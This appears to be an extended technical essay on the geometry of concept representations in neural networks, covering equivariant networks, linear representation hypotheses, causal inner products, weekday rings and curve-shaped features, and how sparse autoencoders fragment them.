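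Buckner's later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, extends his account to memory, imagination and other faculties. A commentary on it, *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), raises different objections. One is that generating a picture of a bell from the concept of a bell doesn't explain why the thought of a bell brings food to mind. The commentary also cites many failures of image generators to combine concepts correctly. In one test of DALL-E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI, people judged that only 22% of the images matched prompts describing how two things were related. Those results are from 2024 or earlier and are weak evidence about current systems, but the conceptual point doesn't depend on them. Tolerance for nuisance variation can explain how a system groups cubes together and spheres together, but not the difference between a cube behind a sphere and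 a sphere behind a cube, which involve the same two categories.

### Keeping track of the transformation

Averaging over a group discards information about which version of the figure was present. Pitts and McCulloch's net still has this information just before it takes the average. If f is the product of cells 1 and 2, its four values are (1, 0, 0, 0) for 1100 and (0, 0, 0, 1) for 0110. Both lists have the same average, but shifting the input shifts the list, so the list is equivariant.

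In 2016 Taco Cohen and Max Welling used this idea to design group-equivariant networks. An ordinary convolutional layer only slides its detector across the image, but a group-equivariant layer might also apply it in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and keep all the results. Rotating the image by a quarter turn then only rearranges the results, and the network can average them at the end if the task requires an invariant answer.

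Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, use equivariance to define "disentangled" representations, which keep the independent ways that the world can vary in separate places. Researchers had long wanted such representations but had no agreed definition. They start with a group that splits into independent parts, G = G₁ × … × G_K. A representation is disentangled if its space splits in the same way, into Z₁ to Z_K, and each part of the group changes only the corresponding part of the space. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) sets out the linear version, in which each part of the group acts by multiplying the vectors in its subspace by a matrix.

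For example, suppose an object can have one of four positions on a ring and one of four hues on a colour wheel. The four hues can be encoded as the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) on a circle, and so can the four positions. If the hue is written before the position, an object with the first hue in the second position is (1, 0, 0, 1). Moving it one step along the ring gives (1, 0, −1, 0). The first two numbers are invariant to movement and equivariant to changes of hue, and the reverse is true of the last two.

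The definition depends on how someone chooses to split the group. Rotations in three dimensions don't split into independent turns about three axes, because the order of the turns matters. Other groups split in more than one way. The group in the hue example also splits into "move one step and change hue together" and "change hue alone". Higgins and colleagues consider such mixtures undesirable, but the mathematics doesn't rule them out. The definition can therefore test whether a representation respects a given division of the world, but someone has to choose the division on other grounds.

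Ordinary image networks develop some of this structure through training. *SEIS* (2026) scored their layers and found that equivariance falls and invariance rises with depth. This is roughly the order that Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein recommend to designers. Training on shifted, rotated and stretched images strengthened both properties. At the narrowest layer of one type of network, it raised the invariance score from about 0.09 to 0.18.

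### Building symmetry in or learning it

The main alternative to building a symmetry into a network is augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data. Building the symmetry in excludes solutions that break it, but equivariant networks are more complicated and often slower. Critics also appeal to the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-built knowledge. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the strict equivariance of its predecessor.

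Most large comparisons of equivariant and ordinary networks come from physics and chemistry, where researchers know the symmetry group exactly. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how solid objects move and collide. With little data, the equivariant network did much better than the ordinary one trained without data augmentation. Augmentation closed the gap when they repeated the data thousands of times during training. With unlimited data, the equivariant network still had about half the error of the ordinary one at every compute budget they tried.

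This advantage stayed roughly constant as compute budgets grew a thousandfold. The fitted curves give a factor of 2.3 for the smallest budget and 1.8 for the largest, a difference well within the uncertainty. However, Brehmer and colleagues measured compute in arithmetic operations rather than hours, and their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. Their largest budget was also about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

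Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building symmetry into a network grows with the amount of computing. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. For each kind, the error fell in proportion to C^−γ, where C is the amount of computing and a larger γ means faster improvement.

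| Network | Geometric information it carries | γ | Error left after ten times more computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | relative positions, no built-in rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles, among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | higher-order quantities that vary more finely with direction | 0.403 | 40% |

This is the best evidence against leaving symmetry to be learned, but symmetry may not account for all of the gain. The last three networks all have rotation symmetry built in, and the differences among them are larger than the difference between EGNN and the unconstrained network. Much of the gain seems to come from the richer geometric information in some of them. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained the unconstrained network with a penalty for breaking the symmetry. This took six times as much compute and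 left γ unchanged, though they tested only one such penalty.

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, studied a network that learns rotation symmetry by augmentation. They rotated a molecule, rotated the network's prediction back, and measured how much the result varied between rotations. An exactly equivariant network would show no variation. In this network, the symmetry error was typically 10% of the total error for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses, so most of the error had other causes.

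The same network failed on one harder target, a component of the electron density that varies very finely with direction. After 2,000 passes through the data, it was predicting zero everywhere. Its symmetry error fell as it failed, because an output of zero everywhere is perfectly equivariant. Domina and colleagues got the network to learn the target by giving it a more detailed description of the directions between atoms, without making it equivariant.

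Learned symmetry is still inexact. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored many of these models for rotation symmetry. Most models with built-in symmetry scored 1.000, while those that had to learn it, including the family that Domina and colleagues studied, scored close to 0. The two findings are compatible because a violation can be easy to detect but small compared with the model's other errors, and whether it matters depends on how the model is used.

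Results elsewhere are mixed. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites one study that found no advantage for equivariant networks in classifying images and another that found a large advantage in dividing spherical images into regions. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) studies turbulent fluids. At every dataset size, an equivariant network given data from only a single point did worse than ordinary networks, while one given data from a wider area did better than the networks it was compared with.

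Part of the disagreement may come from unequal comparisons. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained a network with augmentation and then averaged its outputs over the whole group when testing it. This is Pitts and McCulloch's formula with a trained network as f. With this averaging, the augmented network matched the equivariant one exactly in a small, controlled experiment. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a smaller benefit from averaging over sampled rotations. It reduced their unconstrained network's error but did not make the error fall faster with more computing.

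The result Adly states most confidently is that networks with the wrong group built in did worse than networks with no built-in symmetry, even though the wrong group had the same number of transformations as the right one. Building in the wrong group is a minor risk for molecules, because physics determines which group is right. For chairs there may be no right group, and a network has to learn from examples which changes to ignore.

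## The view that concepts are directions

Some changes of meaning look much simpler than the change from one chair to another. The change from "king" to "queen" resembles the change from "actor" to "actress", and a network could make both by adding the same vector to the point that represents the first word. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to features in general, proposing that networks represent them as directions.

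One reason to expect concepts to be directions is that each layer begins by multiplying its input by weights. Nelson Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step. Researchers could then read and edit features with equally simple arithmetic.

### Offsets between words

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig found that roughly the same arrow separates many pairs of words that stand in the same relation. Suppose a model places four words in a plane, with "king" at (1, 2), "queen" at (3, 2), and their French translations "roi" at (2, 3) and "reine" at (4, 3). The arrow from "king" to "queen" is (2, 0). Adding it to "roi" gives (4, 3), the position of "reine". The arrow from each English word to its French translation is (1, 1).

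Real word vectors follow this pattern less neatly. The usual test is to complete the analogy "a is to b as c is to what?" by calculating b − a + c and picking the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on early tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger one called BATS. Constant offsets therefore exist for some relations, but they are less general than the early results suggested.

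### Four meanings of "linear"

Researchers now use "linear" for at least four claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes the first three in the table. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a precise version of the last.

| Sense | What it means for English and French | Usual test |
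|---|---|---|
| Constant displacement | The same arrow leads from each English word to its translation | Compare the differences between pairs |
| Linear readout | A weighted sum of the activation vector's numbers reveals the language | Train a probe |
| Steerable direction | Adding one vector switches the output to French and changes nothing else | Steer the model |
| Sum of sparse features | The activation vector is a sum of arrows, one per active feature, and "French" is one of them | Train a sparse autoencoder |

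One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to respond partly to whether a text is about men and still score well. Steering with that probe's weights might then change the gender of the people in the output as well as the language.

The claims also vary in scope. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature a network uses is a direction. There are counterexamples, such as the rings that some language models use to represent days of the week. In the weak version, only some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute this version, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of those features. They propose testing one feature at a time, in a specified model, layer and set of inputs. Yao and colleagues also describe the hypothesis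 as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on the choice of feature. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg studied a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network did encode the position as a set of directions, but relative to the player about to move rather than by colour. This is one of the best results in favour of the hypothesis. It also shows how a defender can always blame a failure on the wrong choice of feature.

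### From next-word probabilities to directions

Park and colleagues start from the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x), which is the activation vector of its last layer. It also has a fixed vector γ(y) for every word y that it could output. The probability of each word depends on the dot product of the two:

P(y | x) is proportional to exp( λ(x) · γ(y) )

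The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), so the difference between two word vectors is automatically a probe for the choice between those words. By Park and colleagues' definition, a concept such as male→female has a direction if the differences for all its word pairs point the same way. That direction is then a probe for every pair.

Steering changes the context vector. A good steering vector for male→female should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. English→French and English→Russian are not causally separable, since a word cannot make both changes at once. Park and colleagues prove that the steering vector for one concept must have a dot product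 of zero with the word-vector direction of every concept causally separable from it.

The four-word model shows why this matters. Suppose the context vector after "Long live the" is (−1, −1). The table gives the probabilities before and after two attempts to steer towards female words.

| Context vector | king | queen | roi | reine | French words in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), unsteered | 78% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
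| (1, −1), after adding (2, 0) | 6% | 44% | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| (1, −3), after adding (2, −2) | 10% | 78% | 1% | 10% | 12% |

Adding (2, 0), the arrow from "king" to "queen", also makes the model much more likely to answer in French. Adding (2, −2) changes only the gender, because its dot product with the French direction (1, 1) is zero. The best probe and the best steering vector for the same concept are different lists of numbers.

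### Choosing an inner product

To say that two concepts are perpendicular, one needs an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. The dot product is the most familiar one, but training gives no reason to prefer it, because the model's output depends only on the dot products between context vectors and word vectors. Multiplying the second coordinate of every word vector by ten and dividing that of every context vector by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it increases the angle between the gender and French directions from 45° to 84°. In general, the probabilities stay the same if every word vector γ is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and every context vector λ by the inverse transpose of A.

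Park and colleagues therefore add a principle of their own, that causally separable concepts should be perpendicular. They call any inner product that satisfies it a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says almost nothing about its gender. This leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ), the covariance matrix of the word vectors, plays the same role as Σ in Svendsen and colleagues' whitened similarity. The principle leaves one free quantity per dimension, and Park and colleagues say that they have no reason for their choice beyond its simplicity.

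For the four words, the inverse covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying it by the French direction (1, 1) gives (0, 4), whose dot product with the gender direction (2, 0) is zero, so the two concepts are now perpendicular. Multiplying the same matrix by (2, 0) gives (2, −2), the steering vector that worked. The causal inner product thus connects three of the senses of "linear" by turning a displacement between words, which is already a probe, into a steering vector.

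Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, using 27 concepts. Most were grammatical, such as singular→plural, and the rest included gender, capital cities and translation. For each concept, they averaged the arrows for all word pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining arrow pointed the same way. For every concept except thing→part, as in "bus" and "seats", the match was much better than for 100,000 random word pairs. The French→Spanish direction, although computed from single words, also separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. When the researchers steered the model towards female words after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word, and stronger steering pushed "king" out of the top five.

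Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and the exceptions generally made sense, such as pairs of verb forms. The ordinary dot product gave similar results in LLaMA-2 but failed in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, where the causal inner product still worked.

This theory applies only to the last layer, where the probability formula holds. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear probes and the strongest steering in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. The theory is therefore weak justification for a probe in those layers. The method also works only for words that the model stores as a single unit, which excludes "princess" because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to longer names.

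### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represent a feature such as "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. They then derive the shapes that groups of features should form.

Park and colleagues prove that the vectors for a category's k members form a simplex (a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four) if, for every way of dividing probability among the members, some context produces it. To see why, suppose the vector for "bird" lay exactly halfway between those for "mammal" and "fish". Its score in any context would be the average of the other two scores, so no context could make "bird" the most likely of the three. The three vectors therefore can't lie on a single line if each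 member is to be the most likely in some context.

In a hierarchy of concepts, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's should be perpendicular to the parent's vector. If "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 1, 0), because the difference (0, 1, 0) is perpendicular to "animal". Moving an animal's vector in the direction of this difference makes it more mammal-like without making it more or less animal-like. Park and colleagues reported these patterns in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies.

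### The whitening objection

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) ran the same code on categories that should not show these patterns. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", formed simplices as the animal categories had. The animal categories also formed simplices when a random, untrained matrix replaced the model's word vectors.

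High dimension explains much of this. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. Simplices arise just as easily, since three random points form a triangle unless they fall on a line. Whitening pushes the vectors further apart, and if there are at least as many dimensions as words, it can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), a largely supportive study, reports simulations in which, given enough dimensions, the learned representations tended to be nearly perpendicular whether or not the concepts depended on one another.

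The hierarchy result looks safer at first. If "mammal" and "animal" were simply two unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between their difference and "animal" would be about −0.71 instead of 0. But Golechha and colleagues give an example with made-up categories that passes this test too. Let the vocabulary be six letters with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its members, then:

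- blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)
- lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- lant − blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of the last vector with "blegg" is exactly zero. The hierarchy passes because the parent's average includes the child's own letter. Pairing "lant" with the wrong parent, the average of d, e and f, gives a cosine of −0.5. A nonsense hierarchy therefore shows the same contrast between true and shuffled parents that Park's team found, so their comparison doesn't rule out a trivial explanation.

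A better test would estimate parent and child from separate sets of words and compare real hierarchies with nonsense ones of the same size and nesting. The pattern should also hold without whitening, and separable concepts should be closer to perpendicular than expected by chance.

Two studies supply parts of such a test. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found nearly perpendicular parent–child differences in Gemma 2B with and without whitening, so whitening cannot be the whole explanation. The same pattern appeared in vectors calculated from how often words occur together, which suggests that it needs no special mechanism for hierarchy. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied Park and colleagues' estimator to texts about mathematical structures in two versions of R1-Qwen. Over 120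 pairs of a concept and one of its ancestors, the cosine was about −0.67, whereas the theory predicts 0. The cosine for unrelated concepts was −0.70, so this measure barely distinguished a concept's ancestors from unrelated concepts.

The evidence for a special geometry of categories and hierarchies is therefore weak. Even where simplices aren't just an effect of high dimension, they may result from training to classify. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier work on "neural collapse", in which the categories of an image classifier end up at the corners of a simplex in its last layer. The objection about high dimension weakens the earlier results on word pairs much less. High dimension makes random arrows perpendicular to one another, so it can't explain why the arrows for 26 concepts lined up, or why adding a vector turned "king"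 into "queen".

### Concepts that are not perpendicular

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) looked at the angles between concepts in the middle layers and found them informative because they were not right angles. They built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences between the opposites in ten pairs. They then compared the positions of 360 words along these axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans.

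In two Llama models, the correlation between a word's position on an axis and its human rating ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8, depending on the axis. The angles between axes also matched the survey. If people who rated something as beautiful tended to rate it as soft, the two axes had a high cosine. The three main components covered more than 45% of the total variation in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the axes were perpendicular, each would account for 3.1%, so any three would cover about 9%. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that human ratings reduce to about three dimensions, roughly good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive.

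When a word was steered along one axis, the side effect on another axis generally grew with the cosine of the angle between them. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to describe it as soft. By Park and colleagues' standard, a vector with such side effects is not a proper steering vector for beauty, since a thing can be both beautiful and hard. A causal inner product would make the beauty and softness axes perpendicular and hide their association.

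Both approaches can be right because they measure different things. Park and colleagues study which concepts can vary independently, while Kozlowski and Boutyline measure which concepts people and models associate. The first approach is more useful for editing one feature without changing others. The second is better for predicting the effects of a crude edit, and it is closer to Churchland's idea that a concept gets its content from its neighbours.

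### Attributes with thresholds

A direction represents how strongly a concept applies, but many concepts either apply or don't. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) therefore adds a threshold to each direction. An attribute such as "can fly" then covers everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a concept is the region where several attributes overlap. "Bird" might be the overlap of "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Adding "can hunt" shrinks the region to something like "eagle". These regions are always convex, as Gärdenfors thought natural concepts should be.

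The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that orders concepts by the objects they cover and the attributes those objects share. Xiong proves that directions with thresholds always produce such an ordering, called a lattice. But any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces one, even one filled in at random, so the theorem is no evidence about language models. It doesn't show whether the boundaries fall in the right places, which is what matters.

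Xiong tested this with WordNet terms in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The directions recovered attributes of animals, plants and foods with F1 scores of 78 to 83, and of events and mental states with scores of about 70 to 75. Random directions scored about 45 to 50. GPT-4o supplied the attribute labels, so the scores partly measure agreement between language models. Predicting which concepts include which others was harder, with scores between 57 and 77. In one of the fifteen cases, a simpler method based on averages did better.

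The operation for finding what two concepts have in common is less convincing. Nothing is both a sparrow and a robin, so their intersection should be empty, but the method returned "sparrow", "robin", "songbird" and "warbler". These look more like neighbouring concepts than a logical intersection.

### How many directions fit

*Representational Capacity* measures the room for superposition by counting how many nearly perpendicular directions a given width allows. Garg and colleagues address the harder question of how many features a layer can store if linear probes must read all of them accurately. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once and d the number of dimensions.

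| How the features are read | Dimensions needed, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any method, however complicated | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear probes | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |

The k² comes from interference between active features. To keep a probe's total error below ε, each of up to k active features must contribute an error below about ε/k. Random directions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so d must grow like k²/ε².

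The number of features is therefore much less of a constraint than the number active at once. By the formula for linear probes, going from a million features to a billion requires only 50% more dimensions, while doubling the number active at once requires four times as many. Letting the probes use a threshold or a simple non-linear function hardly helps. These worst-case figures cover every possible combination of active features, so a real model could need fewer dimensions if the combinations that cause probe errors were rare.

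Linear readout requires each feature's probe to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that *other* features add to the activation vector. Garg and colleagues also point out that the features' own directions need not be perpendicular to each other, contrary to a common belief. The four-word model is an example. Its steering vectors for gender and French, (2, −2) and (0, 4), are 135° apart, and its probes, (2, 0) and (1, 1), are 45° apart, but each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's steering vector. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all the features point in almost the same direction and linear probes can still read them accurately. Such arrangements need long vectors. If every probe and every feature vector has a length close to 1, each feature must nearly line up with its own probe, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

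## The view that concepts are curved surfaces

A direction suits a concept that comes in degrees, such as how positive a film review is. It suits the days of the week less well, because they repeat in a cycle and a straight line never returns to its starting point. Many researchers now argue that the geometry of a feature matches the structure of what it represents. In Goodfire's examples, language models represent weekdays and months as rings and historical years as a smooth curve, while image models place colours on surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness.

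### Weekday and month rings

A ring lies in a plane, and every point in a plane is the sum of a horizontal part and a vertical part. Someone who holds that features are directions can therefore reply that a ring is only two one-dimensional features. This reply fails if the ring is an irreducible feature, as defined in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024). A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its space makes it either separable or a mixture. A separable feature splits into two parts that vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of a place might. A mixture splits into parts that are never active together, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction.

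A continuous ring is neither separable nor a mixture. It isn't separable because its coordinates depend on each other. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical coordinate to be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because a circle looks the same from every angle. The ring isn't a mixture because no straight line contains more than two of its points. Seven tight clusters on a ring are harder to classify, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the activations. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure how separable and how mixed a feature is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

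Engels and colleagues looked for such features using sparse autoencoders for two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped dictionary directions that had high cosine similarity to one another, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. They found rings for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 rings ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. They could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups, and they don't know whether interpretable examples are rare or their method misses them.

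They also tested whether models use the rings, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, roughly as many as it would get by guessing, so a model can have a ring without being able to calculate with it.

In the two more capable models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations for the starting day or month. They then moved the point to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The position in the plane is therefore enough for later layers to identify the day in the question. This result doesn't show that those layers calculate by rotating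 the circle.

### Seven points or a continuous ring?

These rings contradict the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they are compatible with another meaning of "linear". In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah argues that the important properties of linearity are that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. A ring can have both properties. If its points move away from zero as the intensity increases, the ring sweeps out a cone. The position around the cone represents the day, and the distance from zero represents how strongly that day is present. Engels and colleagues saw roughly this shape in their data.

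Olah also points out that one can describe the cone as a collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray from zero. The ring would be a more natural unit if it were continuous, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" on a day shifted the activation vector towards the previous day and "very late" shifted it towards the next.

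Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interpret them differently. Clock times moved the activation vectors by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of about the same size as clock times did. The model does represent the hour, but along a direction at 88° to the plane of the ring. Moving an activation vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by at most a little over a minute, while moving it equally far along the early–late direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

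Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days either. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation vector towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the activation vectors for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the vectors formed seven clusters with little between them.

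The weekday ring is therefore better described as seven points in a circular order than as a continuous curve. The order is still real, and seven points in a plane differ from seven unrelated directions. Weekdays are also an unfavourable test for the continuous view, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### Distances along a curve

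If colours or dates form continuous shapes, distances on those shapes may also correspond to distances between the colours or dates themselves. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair. The distance between two dates, for example, is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the year. They assume that each value has its own direction and that a small change in the value makes a small change in the direction. A range of values then forms a curve and a cycle forms a loop, though either may be bent or stretched.

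They also assume that the cosine between the vectors for two nearby values depends only on the distance d between those values, so cosine = g(d²), where g falls from 1 as d increases. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, which for small d is close to −2g′(0)d². Each small step along the manifold is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step between values. Because this factor is the same everywhere, the small steps add up to a path whose length is also proportional to the distance between the concepts. Straight-line distances across the manifold's bends need not be proportional to it. This makes Shepard and Chipman's second-order isomorphism more exact by specifying which distances should match.

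For dates, distance around the loop closely matched distance in the calendar, with a correlation of 0.97 in vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model. Modell and colleagues call the match for colours only weakly plausible. In both cases they first had to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions, although the discarded dimensions also showed clear structure.

The years of the twentieth century were in nearly perfect order along a curve in GPT-2, but recent years were too far apart for an evenly spaced scale. Modell and colleagues fitted the distances much better, with a correlation of 0.99, by replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the gap between 1990 and 1999 is nearly five times the gap between 1900 and 1909. A model would plausibly distinguish recent years more finely, since people probably write more about them. But *any* curve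 matches some rescaling of the years, and the researchers chose this one after the ordinary scale had failed. The fit is evidence only because the scale is simple, and a second model with a different release date would be a better test.

### Adding curves and directions together

An activation vector usually encodes several things at once. The natural way to combine curves with directions is to let each active feature contribute one point from its own manifold:

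x = m₁ + m₂ + … , where each mᵢ is a point on manifold Mᵢ and only a few of the many manifolds are active

The activation vector for "Tuesday" might be the sum of a point on the weekday ring and a vector for English. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "weak linear representation hypothesis" for the general version, in which the manifolds are nearly perpendicular and some are rays.

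They also propose a way to separate the two kinds of component. A point moving along a ray moves in the direction in which it already lies from zero, whereas a point moving around a circle centred on zero moves at right angles to that direction. Keeping only the part of an activation vector that lies along the directions in which nearby activations vary should therefore preserve the rays and remove the circles. This worked almost perfectly in a small network trained to reconstruct a list of eight numbers and to do modular addition, for which it used circles. The network could still reconstruct the list, but its accuracy on the addition fell to chance.

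In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, Mackey and colleagues found that the straight part held most of the interpretable content. This is weaker evidence against curves than it seems, because they measured interpretability with the J-lens, a linear map from activation vectors to words, which could favour linear structure. Their test would also count Olah's cone as straight, because each of its points lies on a ray.

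*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes a more specific kind of sum in its Minkowski representation hypothesis, named after the Minkowski sum, an operation that adds shapes. Each active group of features has a set of landmark points and contributes a weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Its contribution therefore stays inside a convex region with landmarks at the corners, much like one of Gärdenfors's concepts. The representation of an image patch showing a rabbit might add together a mixture of animal landmarks, a mixture of left, centre and right, and a mixture of foreground and background.

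Attention layers give a reason to expect this, because each part of such a layer, called a head, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. However, those vectors change with every input, so the argument doesn't show that one fixed set of landmarks works for all inputs. The experiments, on the image network DINOv2, are preliminary. Ten landmarks per image rebuilt the activation vectors at least as accurately as a sparse autoencoder did, but fitting landmarks to a single image is easier than fitting one dictionary that must work for every image.

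Even if the hypothesis is true, the activation vectors from one layer don't always determine which shapes were added together. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the sum of two triangles but also the sum of three line segments. *Into the Rabbit Hull* suggests using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such decompositions.

### Why sparse autoencoders break up curves

Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a ring in a plane. Four directions (right, left, up and down) can produce any point in the plane, but most days need two of them at once. With seven directions, one per day, each day needs only one. A sparse autoencoder's penalty depends on how many directions are active, and its dictionary has thousands available, so training favours the seven. The autoencoder then reconstructs the ring accurately but represents it as seven separate features.

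When a sparse autoencoder splits a manifold into several features, they can be hard to recognise as parts of one thing. Goodfire found a manifold of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder divided it among 23 features, and none of their automatically generated labels were about rhyme. The labels included "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Geometry descriptions involving triangle sides and right triangles".

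Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this with artificial data built from known shapes. They made six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments, and placed these 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They then generated data by adding together points from a few shapes at a time. Sparse autoencoders represented a shape in one of three ways, depending on how many directions could be active at once.

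| Outcome | Which directions are active as the point moves along the shape | Statistical links between the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few throughout, in changing amounts | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Different ones in each region | Strongly negative |
| Dilution | Many, in overlapping sets | Mixed |

Capture worked best with about four active directions. Fewer led to shattering and more led to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues tried five sparse autoencoder designs on Llama 3.1 8B, and on average the result was dilution. Along the curve for years, some directions became active every ten years, according to the last digit, while others followed the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of a temperature manifold with a feature for cold weather at one end and one for extreme heat at the other.

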